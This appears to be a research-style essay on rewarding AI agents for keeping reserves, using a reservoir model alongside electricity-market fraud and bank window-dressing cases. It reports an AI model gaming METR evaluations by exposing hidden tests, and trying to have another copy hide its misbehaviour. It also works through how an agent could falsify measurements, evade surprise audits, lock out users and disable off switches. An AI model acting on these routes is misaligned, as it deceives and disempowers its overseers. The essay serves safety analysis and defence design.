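| 50 | 50 | 2.0 | 23% |
| 30 | 70 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 10 | 90 | 6.0 | 64% |
| 5 | 95 | 6.5 | 59% |
| 0 | 100 | 7.0 | 35% |

The agent's reward keeps rising as it replaces workers with water, but the chance of recovery peaks at nine or ten workers and then falls. Overseers who checked at ten workers would conclude that the buffer term was working well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of an online content recommendation system. Its reward counted advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. The total value to the designer rose at first, then fell below its starting level.

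The damage depends on how far the uncounted features can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one of them can fall far enough, and if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. A crew cannot have fewer than zero workers, which limits the loss in this example. Advance sales have no such limit, because the agent can keep selling future deliveries even after it has promised more water than will ever flow in.

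A buffer reward that stops rising at a target removes some of the pressure. With a target of 90 units, the agent would earn no extra buffer reward by replacing the last ten workers with water. But it would still have a reason to dismiss them if it could keep their wages as income.

A small buffer reward can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which the reward function is correct except that it also rewards reaching a useful intermediate state, by a twentieth as much as reaching the final goal. The agent can still do best by staying in the intermediate state and collecting the small reward at every step, because after reaching the goal it would wait a very long time for the next reward.

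### Five ways to falsify the measure

Counting every part of the buffer does not help if the counts themselves are wrong. An agent could raise its score in at least five ways:

- The reserve exists only on paper. The agent counts 20 units that a neighbouring town has promised to supply, although the neighbour has promised the same water to three other towns.
- The reserve is present only on reporting days. The agent borrows water the night before a monthly reading and returns it the next day.
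- The backups share one point of failure. The agent installs several spare pumps on the same power line.
- The depletion moves to an unmeasured place. The agent pumps 20 units of groundwater into the reservoir, so the gauge rises although the region has no more water than before.
- The sensor or the definition changes. The agent recalibrates the gauge, or persuades the overseers to count water below the outlet pipe, which nobody can use.

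An agent could also raise the stock by refusing water to people who need it, but in that case the measure would be accurate.

Shared points of failure are easy to miss because every part on the list works. Suppose each pump fails in 10 per cent of shocks and each power line in 5 per cent, all independently. With two pumps on one line, all pumps stop in 6.0 per cent of shocks. Adding a third pump to that line reduces this only to 5.1 per cent, while moving the second pump to its own line reduces it to 2.1 per cent. An agent rewarded for each working pump would add the third pump rather than move the second.

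### Capacity that existed only on paper

US electricity markets have paid large sums for reserves that regulators later judged worthless. In a capacity market, a grid operator pays suppliers to commit to providing power in the future, separately from any payment for the power itself. A lasting cut in demand widens the margin between supply and demand just as extra supply does, so operators have also paid for energy savings.

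In April 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered American Efficient to pay a civil penalty of $722 million and return about $410 million in profits. The company bought sales data from retailers and manufacturers, then claimed the energy savings from efficient products as its own. When a customer bought a $10,619 refrigerator from Home Depot, for example, American Efficient paid the retailer 15 cents. It had no contract with the customer and had done nothing to encourage the sale. FERC found that the company made such claims for more than a billion items.

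Most of the money came from PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people between the Mid-Atlantic coast and Illinois. Over 11 years, American Efficient sold more than 20 gigawatts of what FERC calls "fake capacity". That averages almost as much per year as two nuclear reactors provide. In some years, about a third of the capacity it sold in a particular market came from products that customers had bought before American Efficient had a contract with the products' seller.

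A real emergency did not expose the problem. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026), PJM paid American Efficient about $26.9 million for "overperformance" during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. This may be because the refrigerators were real and did save electricity during the storm. FERC objected that the savings would have happened without American Efficient, which no one could discover by checking that the refrigerators worked. Overseers who reward an agent for building reserves have the same problem if the agent takes credit for reserves that someone else built.

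American Efficient denies wrongdoing (E&E News, *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*). The law allows a federal court to examine the facts afresh before FERC can enforce the penalty (Mondaq, *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate The Constitutional*). The company filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2026. Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order* gives its assets as $1 million to $10 million and its liabilities as about $1.4 billion, so the assets would cover less than 1 per cent of its debts. The case was still in progress on 23 October, when a judge refused the company's request for sanctions against PJM (Geoghegan, 2026, *Grid Operator Defeats American Efficient's Ch. 11 Sanction Bid*).

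Another company, Ketchup Caddy, sold demand response, a commitment by electricity customers to use less when the grid is short of power. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that the company had registered customers without their knowledge or consent. Customers who don't know about a commitment are unlikely to honour it. The registrations totalled 886.6 megawatts over three annual auctions run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and Gulf South, according to S&P Global. The investigation began with an anonymous tip that the company was taking customer data from a utility's website. Utility Dive reports that FERC fined the company $25 million and its owner $1.5 million, and ordered the owner to return $506,502 in profits. In a similar case, Voltus agreed to pay $18 million over reportedly false registrations and overstated capacity, according to RTO Insider's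 *Voltus Agrees to $18M Fine to Settle DR Tariff Violations in MISO*.

Customers can also manipulate a definition in demand response, where operators measure savings against a baseline of normal use. A factory that normally uses 10 megawatts could use 15 while the operator sets its baseline, then return to 10 and claim a saving of 5 megawatts. Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England* describes penalties for baseline manipulation that brought a relatively small financial gain in New England.

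### Banks that shrink for the reporting date

Banks hold capital as a buffer against losses. Regulators require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and they judge that damage partly by the size of each bank's business at the end of the year. A bank can therefore reduce the buffer it has to hold by cutting back its business for a few days at year-end, a practice called window dressing.

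The cuts are large in the market for repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) reports that euro area repo volumes fall by 25 per cent in the days before year-end and by 12.5 per cent before quarter-end. Banks begin to cut back six or seven days before the year ends, and volumes take more than ten days to recover. The total leverage exposure of 22 large banks, a broad measure of their size, was as much as €1.1 trillion (5.9 per cent) lower at year-end than in the preceding quarter.

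Some of this could be seasonal, since customers may also do less business at year-end. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, separated the two causes using quarterly data from 70 of the world's largest banks between 2010 and 2022. The extra capital requirement rises in steps, so a bank just below a step has the most to gain from staying there. Before the requirement took effect in 2016, these banks behaved much like the others at year-end. Afterwards, they cut their year-end derivatives business significantly more than the others did. Naylor and colleagues attribute nearly half of the year-end dip in derivatives to the rule. That is about €30 trillion in face value, or 3 to 5 per cent of global activity. They are more cautious about the effect on repos.

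Averages make this kind of manipulation harder, but the choice of dates matters. Banks shrink at every quarter-end, so averaging the four quarter-ends would remove only part of the distortion. With the repo figures above, the average would still be 15.6 per cent too low, compared with 25 per cent for the year-end figure alone. Torstensson and Welz conclude that daily averages would remove the distortion most completely. To lower a daily average substantially, a bank has to do less business for much of the year, which really does make it smaller.

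FedFin, a consultancy, describes signs of quarter-end window dressing in countries that measure banks' leverage on the last day of the quarter. It contrasts them with countries such as the US that require daily averages. The Federal Reserve has proposed using averages for some measures that US banks now report for a single day each year, with comments due by 18 June 2026. It has also proposed smoothing the steps in the capital requirement.

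The same change would help with the reservoir. Suppose the agent normally keeps 40 units and borrows another 50 for one day in every 28. A reading on that day shows 90 units, while the daily average is 41.8.

### What current AI models do when they can cheat

METR (2026), which tests AI models, found a related problem when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some software tasks, the model raised its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

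METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

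METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the suspicious attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Similarly, if overseers of a buffer threw out every reading that the agent might have falsified, they could have too few left to estimate the reserve.

The result is also weak evidence about how often an agent would falsify a gauge, because METR tested software tasks and notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But it shows that a capable model may exploit a score when it can.

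Experiments with buffer-like rewards have not settled the question. The traffic controller and repair planner experiments measured performance, not attempts to falsify the score, and *BioBlue* involved no training. None of these experiments trained a capable general-purpose model on a buffer target and gave it a chance to cheat.

### Defences and their limits

Each defence works best against a particular kind of falsification, and each leaves something for a capable agent to exploit.

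| How the score goes wrong | Defence | What a capable agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve exists only on paper | Unannounced drawdown tests | Keep only enough real reserve to pass a test of the usual size |
| The reserve is present only on reporting days | Daily averages instead of snapshots | Falsify the daily records |
| The backups share a point of failure | Tests that switch off shared parts, such as a power line | Rely on a shared part that nobody thinks to switch off |
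| The depletion moves elsewhere | Measures of the wider system that overseers withhold from training | Use up a reserve that none of those measures covers |
| The sensor or definition changes | Independent meters, and definitions that the agent cannot edit | Influence the people who run the meters or write the definitions |

Unannounced tests can be rare and still work. If overseers test in a random 5 per cent of weeks, they have a 93 per cent chance within a year of catching a reserve that exists only on paper. If a false reserve earns the agent 5 units of reward a week, a penalty above 100 makes it a net loss on average, but only if the penalty arrives soon after the offence. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 a week, a penalty that comes 11 years later counts for just 0.3 per cent of its size. Overseers should also vary the size of the tests, because if they always release 10 units, the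 agent needs only 10 units of real water to pass.

The tests must also look like ordinary events to the agent. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognised a drawdown test could borrow water for it, just as it could for a scheduled reading. Overseers can make the tests harder to recognise by running them during normal operations and telling as few people as possible beforehand.

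An independent meter helps only if its readings reach whoever gives the reward. The operators of two other markets, MISO and ISO New England, had disqualified American Efficient, but the company chose not to tell PJM. The independent market monitors for PJM and MISO later referred the company to FERC. A second meter also needs to be independent of the agent. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If one copy managed the reservoir and another checked the gauges, the overseers could not treat the second as an independent check.

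Overseers can detect falsification that the other defences miss by withholding some measures from training. For example, they could reward the agent for the reservoir's gauge reading but withhold a groundwater survey. If the gauge showed the reservoir rising while the groundwater fell, they would know that the score had become misleading. But this works only while the survey has no effect on training. If overseers discarded every version of the agent that failed the check and trained another, they would eventually select one that passed, whether or not it was honest. If each dishonest version had a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is 88 per cent.

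METR makes a similar argument about the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If an agent suddenly stops failing audits, overseers should therefore look for new ways it could be cheating.

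None of these checks helps with parts of the buffer that the overseers have not thought to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the robot to leave every uncounted feature unchanged, which is hard to enforce when nobody can list them all. The other is to revise the reward regularly so that it counts the features where a small improvement is currently worth most. In the earlier example, the overseers would reward water at first and start rewarding repair workers when only about ten were left.

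They prove that regular revision improves the outcome if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. If the agent dismissed all 50 workers before the first review, the overseers would discover the mistake too late. Even frequent reviews help only if the overseers can still change the reward, and an agent that benefits from the current reward may have a reason to stop them.

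## Would protecting a buffer give an AI a reason to take control of the system?

An agent rewarded for a fuller reservoir earns less when people use the water, so it may gain by controlling who can use it. Suppose the reservoir agent now only looks after the water instead of selling it, and receives 0.1 a week for each unit above 30. Farmers have their own gate and normally take 10 units a week, the same as the inflow, so the stock stays at 60. In one week out of 20 they take 20 units, which leaves 50, and the next week they take none. The agent earns 2.95 a week on average, a discounted total of 295 at γ = 0.99.

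If the agent locks the gate, the reservoir fills up in four weeks, and the agent's future payments are worth 694. Overseers might notice the lock and switch the agent off at once, ending its payments. If the chance of this is below 57 per cent, the agent's expected payments are still higher than if it left the gate unlocked. An agent that could disable its off switch first would avoid that risk.

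### The argument and its premises

The argument has four steps:

- The reward depends on how much buffer there is, whoever changes it.
- People draw on the buffer, and the agent can predict their use only roughly.
- Restricting people therefore raises the reward that the agent can expect.
- Overseers who object can lift the restriction or switch the agent off. Both lower the expected reward, so the agent gains by preventing them.

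The second step is not true of every system. If dry weather caused most of the losses, a second tank might protect the buffer better than a lock. The third assumes that the agent can restrict people and loses little reward by doing so. Overseers could increase that loss by also giving the agent a reward of 1 for every unit the farmers receive, but this would only shorten the lock. The agent would lose 40 over four weeks without deliveries, then gain about 4 more every week from then on with a full reservoir. It would therefore lock the gate until the reservoir was full and then open it again.

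An agent can have a motive to avoid shutdown even without a buffer term. The original agent, which earned 10 a week from sales, would lose 1,000 if someone switched it off. A buffer term adds a reason to restrict the people who use the system. Restriction can be justified, as when water authorities ration supplies in a drought. The danger is that the agent would decide on the rationing itself, to raise its score, and resist anyone who tried to overrule it.

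### What the power-seeking theorems add

Turner proves more generally in his thesis that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes have random values, shutdown is the best only one time in ten. The agent doesn't need to value survival for its own sake, because most of the outcomes it might value are available only while it is running. Turner extends the result from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures. He also shows that the share of goals that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

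The theorems count possible reward functions, not how likely training is to produce them, so they do not predict what a particular agent will do. Overseers choose a reward deliberately, and they could choose one for which shutdown is the best outcome. Moving to a state with more options can also delay an agent in reaching the outcome its goal favours. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines the POWER of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from there across many possible goals. It gives a counterexample in which a move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 is no more likely to be optimal than a move to a state with a POWER of 2/3.

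These objections are less reassuring for a buffer term than for most rewards. The theorems concern agents that use resources as a means to something else, whereas a buffer term rewards holding them directly. The reward is also known, so there is no need to reason about random goals. The useful question is whether overseers can write the buffer term so that the agent gets no reward for restricting people, which depends mainly on the baseline.

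### Three baselines and a plate of sushi

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines for their side-effect penalties, each a state to compare with the present one. The starting-state baseline is the state when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the state that would now exist if the agent had never done anything. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

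In the Sushi environment, a dish moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalised for relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten the dish, and the penalty applies whoever caused the change. The agent without a penalty usually left the dish alone, so the safety penalty caused the interference. The simpler unreachability penalty did not have this effect, but only because, as in Box, it was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

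The inaction baseline solved this problem, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. It created another problem in the Vase environment, where a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. Under most of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent was penalized for it at every step. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting. Penalties that counted only irreversible losses avoided it, since taking a vase off a belt is easy to reverse.

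The agents with the stepwise baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. This baseline penalizes the agent for each action once, when it acts, and the agent cannot remove the penalty by undoing its work. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method also simulates what happens if the agent does nothing from then on.

In a further experiment, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases in reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference, including increases, left it alone. A likely reason is that the idle agent in the baseline gets switched off and can then reach nothing. Disabling the switch therefore only increases what the agent can reach, so a penalty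 for decreases does not apply.

The table shows the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi to the person | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Leaves the off switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | yes | mostly no | only if gains count too |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | not tested |

Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the starting-state agents spared the off switch only because disabling it was irreversible. The difference between the two kinds of penalty also did not appear in another test environment, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The off-switch results are therefore weaker evidence than the other two, and all of them come from very small grid worlds in which the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

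### What each baseline would do to the reservoir

The same choice arises if overseers penalize the reservoir agent for each unit the stock falls below a baseline. Suppose the stock starts at 60 and the inflow equals the farmers' normal use.

| Event | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers take 10 extra units | charge for 10 units every week until the stock recovers | no charge | no charge |
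| The agent sells 10 units of the reserve | charge for 10 units every week until the stock recovers | charge for 10 units every week until the stock recovers | one charge for 10 units |
| The agent stops a leak of 20 units, then sells 20 | charge for 20 units every week until the stock recovers | no charge | one charge for 20 units |

Of the baselines, only the starting-state one gives the agent a reason to lock the farmers' gate. The buffer terms in the earlier examples also give it that reason, because they reward the level of the stock regardless of who changed it.

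The inaction baseline lets the agent sell whatever it has saved. Without the agent, the leak would have brought the stock down to 40, so an agent that stops the leak can sell 20 units before the charge begins. If the charge also applied to any excess over the baseline, the agent would have a reason to dump the water it saved.

The stepwise baseline removes both problems, but it relies on a one-off charge. Like the earlier payment for changes in the stock, this charge has to match the price of water to stop a sale. A charge that high would stop every sale, even of water that the next inflow would replace, so overseers would have to exempt a normal week's use.

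They would also have to define what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing at any point, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an idle agent would leave the reservoir's outlet open, almost any amount of water it sold would look harmless by comparison.

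### The price of leaving people alone

An agent penalized only for the depletion it causes has no reason to prevent depletion by others. Suppose the farmers gradually expand their fields and begin to take 12 units a week. The stock falls by 2 units a week, and supply fails in the 16th week. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives no penalty for this decline, so it has no reason to warn anyone, repair a leak or save water for a dry year.

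This loss matters because overseers may want a buffer agent to counter people's tendency to overuse shared reserves, as the groups of language models did in the fishery and energy experiments. But a reward that makes the agent care about the farmers' overuse also gives it a reason to restrict the farmers. No choice of baseline can keep the concern about overuse and remove the reason to restrict the farmers, because both are responses to the effect of other people's actions on the stock.

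Overseers can encourage an agent to protect the buffer without encouraging it to take control by rewarding particular kinds of help. They might reward it for accurately warning that the stock will fall below 40 within ten weeks and for making repairs they have approved, while penalizing it only for its own withdrawals. The farmers and overseers would then decide how to respond to the warning. This works only if they respond in time, and only for the kinds of help the overseers thought to list.

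### Measuring people's options instead of the agent's

Most of the measures so far describe what the agent can do or what state the system is in. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that maximised a related measure, its own empowerment (how much control it has over its surroundings), would avoid irreversible damage but would also have a reason to interfere with others. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that the agent should maximise the power of humans instead. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a revised version with proofs.

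They measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain, without trying to guess which goal the person actually has. In the 2026 version, C(g) is the probability that the person attains goal g, with less weight on goals that take longer. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over all possible goals, and squaring favours goals that the person can attain reliably.

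Suppose a farmer could use the reserve for any one of four purposes. If each is certain to succeed, the farmer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each would succeed only half the time, the farmer has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. The farmer also has 0 bits if the agent sells the reserve and leaves only one possible outcome, or if the reservoir is full but behind a locked gate, even though a gauge reading would indicate a perfect buffer. An agent with this objective therefore has a reason to both preserve the water and keep the gate open.

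The power of several people combines as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over the people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Take two farmers with 2 bits each and ξ = 1. P is then 1. If the agent took all the water from one farmer, P would fall to 0 or less, however much power the other gained. Finally, the agent considers how P will develop over time, and it chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham leave this slack because the measure may miss important aspects of power, which an agent that maximised it fully might sacrifice.

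The experimental evidence is still slight. In the 2025 paper, a robot and a person shared a small grid world where a locked door blocked the person from some of the squares. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

### When would such an agent allow itself to be switched off?

Heitzig and Potham also analyse an agent that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. An enabled button gives the person an extra choice, worth 1 bit of power. But pressing it removes the agent's help, temporarily for the pause button and permanently for the destroy button. If the person has y bits of power with the agent's help and x bits without it, then for most values of x and y the agent enables the pause button and disables the destroy button.

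In the paper's example, y = 100, x = 90 and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in 11. The button is worth 1 bit and a pause loses about 10, so the two roughly balance when a pause happens one time in ten. The condition for the destroy button is much stricter. By the paper's approximation, if the chance of a pause is 5 per cent per step, the agent enables the destroy button only if it expects the chance of that button being used to be below about one in 1,000 per step.

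An agent accepts less risk of being paused when its help is worth more. If its help were worth 50 bits instead of 10, then under the same approximation it would disable the pause button once the chance of a pause exceeded about 2 per cent. An agent in charge of a town's only reserve might be in this position, since its overseers would depend on it most.

As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it might fail. Its model would include a small chance at every step that it stops working, so it would get less reward from plans that leave people dependent on it. The chance has to be larger than 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 and weekly steps, the agent would plan on lasting less than 100 weeks on average. The reservoir agent would then have a reason to keep the hand-operated valves in order and teach the staff to use them. A stronger version includes a chance that the agent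 becomes corrupted and starts to minimise human power. This could also make a destroy button worth having, because someone might need it to stop the agent. Heitzig and Potham's calculation for the two buttons includes neither possibility, so how much difference either would make is unknown.

### Is resistance acceptable if it protects people?

Heitzig and Potham consider it unclear whether their agent's resistance to being paused or destroyed is undesirable, because it resists only when this increases total human power as they measure it. Their view has some merit. If one angry customer could press a button to destroy the agent that keeps a town's water running, everyone else might be better off with the button disabled.

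The agent calculates human power from its own model and uses the result to decide whether to leave the off switch working. This is a problem because overseers need the switch most when the model is wrong. If the agent believes its help is worth 10 bits when it is actually doing harm, it will disable the switch for the same reason a helpful agent would. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and "wishful thinking", and they call for thorough independent testing of their whole approach.

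The button example also ignores why the person might press the button. The agent assumes the person is equally likely to press it whether or not the agent is doing harm. In practice, overseers who try to destroy an agent usually have a reason, and a well-designed agent would treat their attempt as evidence that its own estimate is mistaken. An agent that doesn't do this treats the overseers' judgement as one more hazard to the people it protects.

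Two other predicted effects matter for a buffer. The agent might mislead people about one another when this helps them coordinate. For example, it could falsely tell each farmer that all the others were saving water, which might protect the reserve but would deprive the farmers of the facts they need to judge the agent. The agent might also gain power inadvertently by sharing research findings that only it can understand well enough to use.

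### Does a cap on the reward remove the motive?

The flat-topped term described earlier caps the payment at a stock of 60 units. Locking the farmers' gate then benefits the agent only by keeping the stock from dropping to 50 again, so its future payments rise from 295 to 300 instead of 694.

Another approach is to make the agent risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation, recommends training AIs to value additional resources less and less, with a utility function of the form

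u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the world, and expects to get nothing if it fails. An AI that valued all resources equally would cooperate only in return for more than half of the world's future resources. With α = 0.01 per dollar, an offer of about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will actually pay. A few hundred dollars already give the AI nearly all the utility it can have, so it chooses whichever option is more likely to pay something.

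The next table applies both ideas to the locked gate. In the last row, u is a function of the agent's total discounted payments, again with α = 0.01.

| Reward | Highest chance of shutdown at which locking the gate still pays | Penalty needed to deter locking if it is sure to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no cap | 57% | 399 |
| Capped at 60 units | 1.7% | 5 |
| Linear, agent risk-averse | 5% | 399 |

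Both changes make the agent much less willing to gamble. But if the agent is certain that it would succeed, risk aversion makes no difference, because it still prefers 694 to 295. Forethought acknowledges this limit and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs that would not be sure of success. The cap helps whether or not success is certain, because it reduces what the agent would gain. It does not reduce the gain to zero, so an agent that could lock the gate without risking or losing anything would still do it. But the cap lets the overseers deter the agent with a small penalty, provided that they can define and detect interference.

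The remaining motive for taking control is to make the agent more certain of meeting its target. An agent that holds 60 units in 95 per cent of weeks can still raise that to 99 per cent, and then to 99.9 per cent, by watching the farmers more closely, restricting them further or removing anyone who might interfere. Forethought considers a similar worry, that a risk-averse AI might try to take over to reduce uncertainty about the long-run future, and concludes that the effect is very small and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it. But that argument relies on payments the AI can spend on its own goals. A buffer agent's reward is the state of the buffer itself, so overseers may have nothing else to offer it.

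Risk aversion can also lead to disobedience. According to Forethought, a risk-averse AI may refuse an instruction that raises the risk of what it regards as a catastrophe. It will accept a doubling of the risk if it is at least 50 per cent likely to receive and use its payment even in a catastrophe, and a tenfold increase if that likelihood is 90 per cent. Releasing water from a reservoir can raise the risk far more. In the earlier example with dry weeks, collapse was about 10,000 times as likely at a stock of 30 as at 40. By the same reasoning, the agent would release those ten units only if it were at least 99.99 per cent sure that it could receive and use its payment even after a collapse.

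It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce this kind of caution. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models trained to avoid risk in small gambles also avoided it, substantially but imperfectly, in gambles with astronomically high stakes. Overseers cannot safely test an AI by offering it a real chance to take control, so they have to hope that the training carries over.

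Neither change gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown. With the cap, it still loses 295 if the overseers switch it off. They could compensate it by awarding the same amount at shutdown, but a slightly higher award would give the agent a reason to provoke them into switching it off. The homeostatic reward described earlier, which penalizes squared shortfalls, is never above zero, so an agent that earns nothing else and expects to score zero after shutdown loses nothing by being switched off. In a long drought it would even gain from shutdown, and the overseers might then lose the agent when they needed it most.

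### Limits on what the agent can do

Overseers can also accept that the agent will keep some motive to take control, and limit its ability to do so. They could keep 20 of the 60 units in a second tank that only staff can open. If the agent locked the main gate, the farmers would still have two weeks' supply, which would give the overseers time to regain control. They should leave this tank out of the agent's reward, because otherwise the agent would gain by keeping the staff from using it. But leaving it out gives the agent no reason to protect it, and the agent could even gain by pumping its water into the main reservoir. The tank therefore has to be physically separate from the reservoir, and someone other than the agent has to check its level and practise opening its valves.

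Restricted permissions work in a similar way. The agent could monitor the stock and recommend that staff close a gate, without being able to close it itself. Instructing the agent not to close the gate may not be enough, given that GPT-5.6 Sol used forbidden methods in some of METR's tests, so the restriction should be built into the valves and computer accounts. Staff also have to understand the requests they approve. If the agent is nearly always right, they may start approving everything, which would give the agent control of the gate in practice.

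Heitzig and Potham mention restricting outcomes instead of equipment, by forbidding any action expected to reduce long-term human power. The agent could pursue an ordinary task within that limit. However, they warn that such rules can become impossible to satisfy. In a severe drought, every available action might leave people with less power than before, so the overseers would need another rule for choosing an action.

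Getting permission also takes time. If a pipe bursts and the reservoir loses 5 units an hour, a stock of 60 gives the staff six hours to approve a repair before supply fails, while a stock of 40 gives them only two. Overseers can require human approval for nearly everything when the buffer is large, but when it is small they may have to let the agent act first, perhaps by allowing it to close a gate for an hour before the gate reopens automatically.

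## Would an agent rewarded for holding reserves spend them in a crisis?

The economist Charles Goodhart (2007) argues in *Liquidity Risk Management* that banks cannot use a reserve they must always hold. He illustrates this with a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and finds one taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take him because a local bylaw requires one taxi to stand ready at the station at all times.

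A floor with no exception for emergencies puts the reservoir agent in the driver's position. A buffer term lets the agent spend the reserve, but the agent loses reward when it does. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.1 a week for each stored unit, and a unit spent today takes 20 weeks to replace. By spending it, the agent loses 2 in reward, or 1.8 after discounting at γ = 0.99. If the unit is worth 1.5 to people in an emergency, and the agent's reward for delivering it is also 1.5, the agent still refuses to spend it.

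The agent gives up more reward per unit as it spends more. Suppose the reservoir is full at 100 units and can regain 2 a week after the town takes its 8. A wildfire breaks out, and firefighters ask for 40 units, each worth 1.5 in reward. The agent gives up only 0.1 for the first unit, because the reservoir replaces it within a week. It gives up 1.8 for the fortieth, because refilling then takes 20 weeks. The agent therefore supplies only 32 units, even though supplying all 40 would leave the stock 30 units above the threshold.

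### Buffers that banks are allowed to spend

Banks offer the best evidence on this problem, because regulators designed their buffers to be spent. A bank's capital ratio is its capital, meaning the shareholders' money, divided by its risk-weighted assets. If the ratio falls below a minimum, the authorities wind up or restructure the bank. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, international rules known as Basel III added a buffer above the minimum. A bank may let its ratio fall into the buffer, but it then faces limits on dividends, staff bonuses and the interest it pays on certain bonds. It also faces closer supervision and must submit a plan for restoring its capital.

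To explain why these penalties are needed, Behn, Rancoita and Rodriguez d'Acri (2020) point out in *Macroprudential capital buffers* that some banks kept paying dividends during the financial crisis while already expecting losses. The penalties must be high enough to stop banks from using the buffer needlessly in good times, but low enough to let them use it in bad times.

A bank can avoid the penalties for using its buffer by lending less. Suppose the minimum capital ratio is 10 per cent and the buffer extends to 12.5 per cent. If a bank with 100 in risk-weighted assets and 12.5 in capital loses 1, its ratio drops to 11.5 per cent. It can accept the penalties and keep lending, or it can cut its assets to 92 to bring the ratio back to 12.5 per cent. If it cuts its assets, a loss of 1 removes 8 from the assets that support the economy, and the buffer does not absorb any of the loss.

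### What banks did in 2020

The pandemic was the first serious test of these buffers. The Federal Reserve publicly encouraged banks to use them, and the European Central Bank promised to let banks operate below their buffer requirements until at least the end of 2022. Few banks did so. Abad and Garcia Pascual (2023), in *Usability of Bank Capital Buffers*, examined 71 listed banks in 23 countries and found none that had entered its buffer. On average, the banks' capital ratios were higher in 2020 than in 2019.

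Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2024), in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs*, studied the effect on borrowers using confidential records of loans of at least $1 million from the largest US banks. They compared banks that began the pandemic close to their buffers with banks that had more room. Nearly all the smaller firms borrowed from a single bank, so the researchers could not compare two banks' treatment of the same firm and instead compared firms of similar size in the same industry and county. Banks close to their buffers cut the growth of their lending commitments to smaller firms by 10 percentage points a year more than the other banks did, and their borrowers were up to 11 per cent more likely to drop out of the loan records.

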